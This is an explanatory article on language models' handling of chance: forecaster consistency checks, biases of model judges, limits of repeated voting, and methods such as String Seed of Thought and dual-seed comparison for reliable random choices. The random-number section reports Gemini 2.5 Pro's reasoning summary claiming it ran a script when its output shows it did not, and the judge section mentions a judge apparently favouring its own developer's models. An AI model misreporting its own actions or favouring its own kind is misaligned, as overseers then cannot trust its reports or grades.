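A model that ignored the extra evidence and varied its answers at random would get about half the pairs wrong, so this is a high failure rate. The rate was also surprisingly similar across models, which may mean that some items were flawed, for example because a sentence meant to strengthen the evidence didn't clearly do so. If the failures are real, they matter for forecasting, which requires revising estimates as news arrives. But they aren't a familiar human misconception of chance, and no one has tested people on these items.

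### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Researchers can check a forecast about 2028 today by comparing it with the model's other forecasts. Suppose only a Democrat or a Republican can win an election, and a model gives each a 60% chance. A model trading at those probabilities would pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the Democrat wins and the other worth $1 if the Republican wins. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins. This guaranteed profit of 20 cents is called *arbitrage*.

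Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a measure of inconsistency on this idea. They imagine a market whose prices move as the trader bets, which makes the profit smaller. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q)).

The 60/60 forecast gives 0.041. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although their total is also ten points away from 100%.

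Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to models from 2024. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite. The best current models are probably much more consistent, since they contradicted themselves by less than 2 percentage points on average in Potash's tests.

Consistency did predict accuracy, but how well depended on the check. The best one tested whether

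P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke that rule more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions.

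Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, which probably explains part of the correlation. The forecasters' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

Making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate, as measured by Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had the model forecast related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies that a bettor could exploit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but not reliably on others. Removing an inconsistency in the right way always lowers the total squared error, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If a model gives each candidate in a two-person race a 60% chance, changing both to 50% lowers the total error only from 0.52 to 0.50, whoever wins. Knowing more about the candidates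 could easily reduce the error more.

### Models as judges

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A *judge* model may rate an answer on a scale, mark it right or wrong against a reference answer, or choose the better of two answers. The judge doesn't have to state a probability, so most of its errors are unrelated to misconceptions of chance. But they can bias the results in similar ways, and averaging repeated answers has the same limits as it does for forecasts.

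In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges rated sentences for positivity or toxicity, about 500 for each, using prompts of three lengths and four rating scales. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings differed from human ones by only 0.11 points. On toxicity, they did much better than two standard classifiers, whose averages were 0.8 to 1.0 points too low.

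Changing only the scale could make a large difference, though, moving a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treated 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3 on this scale, so a judge that gives it 0 rates it halfway to the maximum. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the error.

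The judges also marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they differed in the kind of mistake they made. With a short prompt, 81% of their mistakes were accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% with a long prompt.

A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 mistakes in grading 600 answers. If 81% of those mistakes are wrong acceptances, the judge wrongly accepts about 17 answers and wrongly rejects 4, which raises the graded model's score by about 2 percentage points. If 52% are wrong acceptances, the mistakes nearly cancel and the score rises by only about 0.2 points. Two equally accurate judges can therefore give the same model scores that differ by about 2 points.

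Model judges were less consistent on hard cases than on easy ones. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only how much a judge reasoned, 2% of all its verdicts changed, compared with 13.5% of its verdicts on the 47 most disputed answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so many of these changes may be the ordinary variation from asking the same judge twice. Replacing the judge with a different model changed 4% of all verdicts and 36.5% of the disputed ones.

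### Preferring a position

Judges that compare two answers often favour the answer in one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave three models pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often the verdict depended on the order.

| Judge | Order-dependent cases | Chose second both times | Chose first both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
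| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

The remaining cases followed no clear pattern. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second position did not hold in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. According to *DIAL* (2026), sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and how close the comparison is.

More capable judges usually depend less on the position of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% in 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen3 8B, which means one position won about 69% of Qwen3 8B's comparisons. This measure can miss a problem, because a judge that ignored the answers' content and chose the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would score zero.

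Gu and colleagues found that listing order also affects which words models pick when choosing at random, so part of the preference may come from how models process lists in general. The preference isn't a mistaken belief about chance, because choosing the better summary doesn't involve randomness.

### Why ten votes are not ten opinions

A natural remedy for unreliable verdicts is to ask the judge ten times and take the majority, breaking ties with a coin flip. If each vote were independent and right 70% of the time, the final verdict would be right about 90% of the time.

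But one model's votes on the same pair of answers are not independent. Suppose a judge finds two thirds of pairs easy and votes correctly on them 95% of the time. The other third mislead it, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, and it votes correctly on those only 20% of the time. A single vote is still right 70% of the time:

2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70.

With ten votes, the majority is almost always right on the easy pairs, but right on only 2% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is

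2/3 × 1.00 + 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.67.

Ten votes are slightly worse than one here. Repetition removes the occasional slip on easy pairs, but it also removes the lucky guesses on misleading ones. A unanimous verdict on a misleading pair would be wrong despite looking very convincing.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation ρ between votes. The average of n correlated votes varies as much as the average of

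n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.6, so ten votes are worth about 1.6. Even a hundred would be worth less than 1.7.

Averaging judgments from different models is more useful than averaging repeated judgments from one model, because different models are less likely to share errors. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different judges, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%. It would have fallen by 42% if the judges' errors had been independent, similar in size and centred on zero, so the errors seem to have overlapped only a little on these tasks.

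Different models can still make the same mistake, and such mistakes are easy to miss. In their exam test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 judge setups agreed on it, and only the 47 disputed answers were checked manually. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as correct, so the true accuracy could be lower than 96.5%.

The same limits apply to forecasts. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and combine the results, which reduces random variation but keeps any error all five share. Adding more bots doesn't always help. In summer 2026, the team of ten bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The extra bots were weaker on average, and the median forecast gave them as much weight as the best ones.

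### What swapping the order repairs

The standard remedy for position preference is to judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if the same answer wins both times and recording a tie otherwise. A judge that always chooses the second answer then produces only ties, so neither answer gains from its position.

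A simple model shows what this repairs. Let d be how much better answer A really is than answer B, b the judge's bonus for the first position, and v its bonus for some other feature of A, such as length. The judge's preference for A is

- d + b + v when A comes first, and
- d − b + v when A comes second.

The average is d + v. The position bonus cancels, but the length bonus remains. A judge that favors long answers will choose the longer one in both orders, and this agreement will make its verdict look reliable. The same problem arises with a judge that favors answers from its own developer's models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect a similar bias in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which nearly always erred by accepting wrong answers, all written by another Gemini model.

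Swapping doesn't remove random error either. A judge that chose by flipping a fair coin would pick the same answer in both orders half the time, and the procedure would accept those verdicts. Swapping can also discard a lot of information. Applied to Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in *BayesJudge*, it would turn at least 795 comparisons into ties, including some in which one summary was clearly better.

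Removing a preference for length takes a different method, such as comparing answers of similar length or checking the judge against human verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap judges but none in frontier ones, and recommends testing each judge before correcting it. Correcting a judge that doesn't have the bias would penalise long answers that deserved to win.

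## What makes a model's random choices reliable?

Models are much better at turning a random number into an answer than at producing the number. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o could apply a rule for making a 70/30 choice, but the numbers it made up always led to the same answer. Most remedies therefore leave the calculation to the model and change where the randomness comes from.

### A number from outside

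The simplest remedy is to put a random number in the prompt. Suppose a program draws 0.83 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the model must choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. The model assigns the range from 0 to 0.7 to A and the rest to B, so it chooses B for 0.83. Because 70% of such draws fall below 0.7, repeated calls with new random numbers will produce A 70% of the time.

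Gu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When asked to convert a number they were given into a digit from 0 to 9, the four models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test and the two smaller ones failed. All four had the same p-value (0.23), so they probably made the same conversions, and the p-value reflects the numbers they received. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters could convert the numbers to a bell curve. Gemini 3 Pro could draw from a mixture of two bell curves, though Gu and colleagues warn that conversion may fail as the calculation gets more complex.

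It is safer to fix the rule for turning a random number into a choice before the model sees the number. Suppose the model should choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. A draw of 0.83 means B if A is assigned the numbers below 0.7, but it means A if B is assigned the numbers below 0.3. Both rules give the intended probabilities, but a model that chose between them after seeing the number could get whichever answer it preferred.

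A model can also use a tool to generate random numbers. In Foster's tests, this reduced errors to about the level of chance when the prompt stated the probabilities. But the tool can fail unnoticed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the code looked correct but kept returning the same few results, probably because the software restarted each time from the same *seed*, the number from which a generator calculates all its output. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but the Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at almost the same moment could get similar ones. Gu and colleagues suggest keeping the generator running between calls, so that each draw continues from the last.

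A seed from the clock is good enough for settling a tie but not for making a password. If the clock counts microseconds, an attacker who knows the second in which the code ran has only a million seeds to try.

Operators also need to check that the model used the tool, and the model's own account is poor evidence of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro once had to write 1,024 random digits without any tool. According to the summary of its reasoning, it ran a Python script and pasted in the output, but long stretches of the answer repeat the same ten digits in the same order. Operators could use a log of tool calls, kept by the surrounding software, to see whether the tool made a draw and whether the answer matched it.

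### Working through a generator by hand

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a simple random number generator and a seed, and had them do the arithmetic without tools. The generator calculates

state = (1,103,515,245 × seed + 12,345) mod 2,147,483,648,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The last digit of the state is the random digit. With a seed of 1000, the state is 1,856,145,921 and the digit is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the digit right 94% of the time and Qwen3-8B 98%, but Qwen3-1.7B managed only 21%.

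Drawing from a bell curve requires two numbers from the generator. The second calculation starts from the state produced by the first instead of the small seed, so the model has to multiply two numbers that are often around a billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5%.

This is an inefficient way to get one digit, and it still needs a fresh seed for every call. When the models had to choose the seed, they picked some seeds more often than others, so a random seed has to come from the operator, who might as well supply the random number directly.

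The method can also produce outcomes that are well balanced but predictable. Gu and colleagues suggest, for example, creating seeds by numbering the calls and adding a constant, which gives seeds such as 1000, 1001 and 1002. In the formula, the multiplier and the added constant are odd and the divisor is even, so an even seed always produces an odd digit and an odd seed an even one. The digits therefore alternate between odd and even, and using them for coin flips, with odd meaning heads, would give a strict H-T-H-T sequence.

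A test that only counts digits can't detect this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-8B both scored p = 1.00 on such a test, which means their digits were more evenly spread than those in almost any fair sample.

### A string the model writes itself

Some methods try to get the randomness from the model's own text. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a complex, random-looking string and then calculate its choice from it. For a 70/30 choice, the model might write "k7Q#" and add up the numeric codes that computers use for these characters:

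107 + 55 + 81 + 35 = 278.

Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 8. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is B. The prompt doesn't prescribe this calculation, so the models worked out suitable ones themselves. For uneven probabilities, they often used a more complex version that also depends on the order of the characters.

The table shows the total-variation distance from the target in samples of 100 answers. One task was a 30/70 choice, and the other had nine options, one with a probability of 36% and eight with 8% each.

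| Model | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The two best models did about as well as a real random number generator, which missed by 0.04 and 0.13 in samples of this size. With the ordinary prompt, most of the models almost always chose the most likely option.

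Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. A win scored one point and a loss minus one. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero, like a random player's. The model lost when it was prompted only to play the equilibrium strategy or to vary its moves.

The test was easier than it sounds because the model couldn't see earlier moves. Its moves couldn't depend on past results, so the programs could only exploit a tendency to play one move more often than the others. An agent that has the whole match in its prompt could start alternating again, even if it writes a string first.

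### Why a poor string can be good enough

The string doesn't have to be very random, because a calculation that uses every character can cancel out their biases. Suppose a model flips a coin by checking whether the sum of the character codes is odd, and each code has a 70% chance of being odd. With n independent characters, the chance of an odd sum differs from one half by

0.4ⁿ / 2.

That is 20 percentage points for one character, 8 for two, 1.3 for four and 0.03 for eight. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version of this result. In practice, longer strings helped only up to a point. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.45 with 8 characters to 0.14 with about 25, then rose to 0.26 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes, which become more likely in longer calculations.

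The cancellation fails if the model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with 7, which is also the number models pick most often from 1 to 10. This did little harm when it used the whole string, but in 50 cases it used only the first character. That character was 7 in 45 of these cases, and 43 of those 45 came out as tails.

It also fails if the model keeps writing the same string, because a calculation can't produce more variety than its input has. In Irregular's tests, one password made up 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. If a coin flip were calculated from such strings, the side that password gives would come up at least 36% of the time, and 68% of the time if the other strings split evenly between heads and tails.

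Models also need to be able to do the arithmetic. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, the method produced less even results on fair coin flips than an ordinary prompt did. Misaki and Akiba advise having the model write out its calculation, because it may otherwise make up a derivation that doesn't use the string.

### Comparing two strings

Models' random strings are often far from random. For *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

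Their remedy, *dual-seed comparison*, has the model write two strings of 16 characters and shuffle each one. The model then compares the strings position by position, writing 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. It reads the resulting 16 binary digits as a whole number and divides by 65,536. For example, 1101010001111011 is 54,395, which gives 0.83. The model can then convert this number as if it had been supplied from outside.

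Comparing the two characters removes much of the bias. If they are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, however lopsided the distribution is. The remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0. Guo and colleagues' measurements imply that two independent characters would match about 2% of the time, so 49% of comparisons should give a 1.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, including an even spread and a bell curve. For each combination of model and distribution, they measured the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of values below any point. The gap was smaller with dual-seed comparison than with either direct requests or String Seed of Thought in 24 of the 25 combinations. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the even spread, the gap was 0.72 with direct requests, 0.24 with String Seed of Thought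 and 0.14 with dual-seed comparison.

But 95% of fair samples of this size would have a gap below 0.096, and the new method's average gap was that small in only 12 of the 25 combinations. The comparison also put String Seed of Thought at a disadvantage. Misaki and Akiba developed it mainly for choices among listed options, and in this comparison it had to use 16 characters, fewer than the roughly 24 that worked best in their own test.

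Guo and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to write medical quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions. They used a simpler version of the method, without shuffling. The table shows where the model put the correct answers.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 20% | 64% | 13% |
| String Seed of Thought | 15% | 32% | 38% | 16% |
| Dual-seed comparison | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

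Part of this success may come from more detailed instructions, because only the dual-seed prompt specified exactly how the model should turn its string into a position.

The model's strings are still the weak point. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the gap was smaller in every test when a program generated the strings, falling from 0.14 to 0.06 for Claude on the even spread. Misaki and Akiba found the opposite on uneven choices, where DeepSeek-R1 did better with its own strings than with random ones supplied in the prompt. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Guo and colleagues used a program for all the calculations, so only the quality of the strings mattered. DeepSeek-R1 had to do the arithmetic itself and may have written strings that were easier to work with.

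Correct arithmetic wasn't always necessary. MiniMax M2.5 got the full comparison of its two strings right in only 6% to 24% of cases, but in four of the five distributions, the mistakes hardly changed how well its values matched the target. Incorrect binary digits can be as evenly distributed as correct ones. Such mistakes do little harm in a simulation, but they matter in a lottery, where outsiders must be able to check that the result followed from the strings. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for cryptographic keys or wherever money is directly at stake, because an attacker could predict the strings.

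### Filtering coin flips

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) adapted *rejection sampling*, a standard statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A program flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, which should keep every tail and keep each head with probability 3/7. Out of 100 flips, this keeps about 50 tails and 21 heads, so about 30% of the kept flips are heads. If the model rejects a flip, the program flips again.

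The model still has to make a random decision about each head, which is exactly what models are bad at. The method helps because mistakes in that decision only partly affect the result. Say the model keeps heads 10 percentage points too often, so 53% of the time instead of 43%. The share of heads among the flips it keeps is then

0.5 × 0.53 / (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5) = 35%.

A model that made the same 10-point error when choosing heads or tails directly would produce 40% heads. For a fair coin, the model only has to accept every flip, and the program supplies all the randomness.

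Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0% to 100%. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from 20 percentage points to 6. By comparison, 100 real random draws would miss by about 3 points. In most cases, the other models' errors also fell by more than half.

Some of the improvement came from the prompt's wording. Xiao and colleagues removed the outside randomness by showing Llama 3.1 heads every time, and its average error in deciding whether to keep that result was 12 points. The model often used the wrong formula for this decision. Making it use the right one raised the error to 18 points, so the prompt seems to have helped partly by accident.

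Filtering works less well when one side of the coin is very unlikely. Xiao and colleagues calculated when it is sure to beat a direct choice, assuming that the model makes equally large errors with both methods but never rejects a flip it should always keep. The error must be below 43 percentage points for a coin with 30% heads, but below 11 points for one with 10% heads. Discarded flips also require extra calls to the model. The program that flips the fair coin could easily flip one with 30% heads instead.

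### Listing the options first

Another approach builds on models' ability to describe distributions. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), as Gu and colleagues summarise it, asks a model for several candidate answers and a probability for each. A model asked for one café name might give the same suggestion every time, while a list also brings out less obvious names. The method restores variety, but the final choice is random only if a program draws from the list using the stated probabilities.

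Taking the first candidate could bring back the model's bias towards certain choices. When Gu and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for batches of random digits, certain values still came first more often than others, even though the digits could be spread fairly evenly overall.

String Seed of Thought can also produce more varied answers to open questions. Misaki and Akiba had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question in a benchmark eight times. On average, 4.7 of the eight answers were distinct with an ordinary prompt and 6.2 with the string method. A random string supplied in the prompt did almost as well, at 6.0. A random number tool reached only 5.7, partly because the model often called it incorrectly.

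These remedies can make a model's choices more varied, but they don't correct mistaken probabilities. A program can draw perfectly from a model's list and still reproduce any mistakes in it. For example, a perfect draw would not have improved GPT-4o's descriptions of survey answers, and a random number tool did not help Nemotron when it chose the wrong probabilities in Foster's game.

### Training for variety

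Training could in principle correct a model's own probabilities, so that it could choose randomly without extra text or tools. Ordinary post-training tends to distort them instead, because it pushes the model towards whichever answer earns slightly more reward.

Gu and colleagues point to two alternatives from 2024. Hu and colleagues trained models with *generative flow networks*, which are designed to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward were 1.1 for 7 and 1 for each of the other nine digits, a model trained this way should answer 7 about 10.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a model directly to match a target distribution. Misaki and Akiba mention newer methods that reward variety as well as quality, or train the model to prefer good answers that are rare.

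Gu and colleagues call the results promising but say it is unclear whether such training would work as part of a general assistant's post-training. Other training stages might undo the variety, or the variety might weaken other abilities. A model could also learn to spread its answers evenly over ten digits without learning to follow a 70/30 split, so researchers would need to test it on distributions it wasn't trained on.
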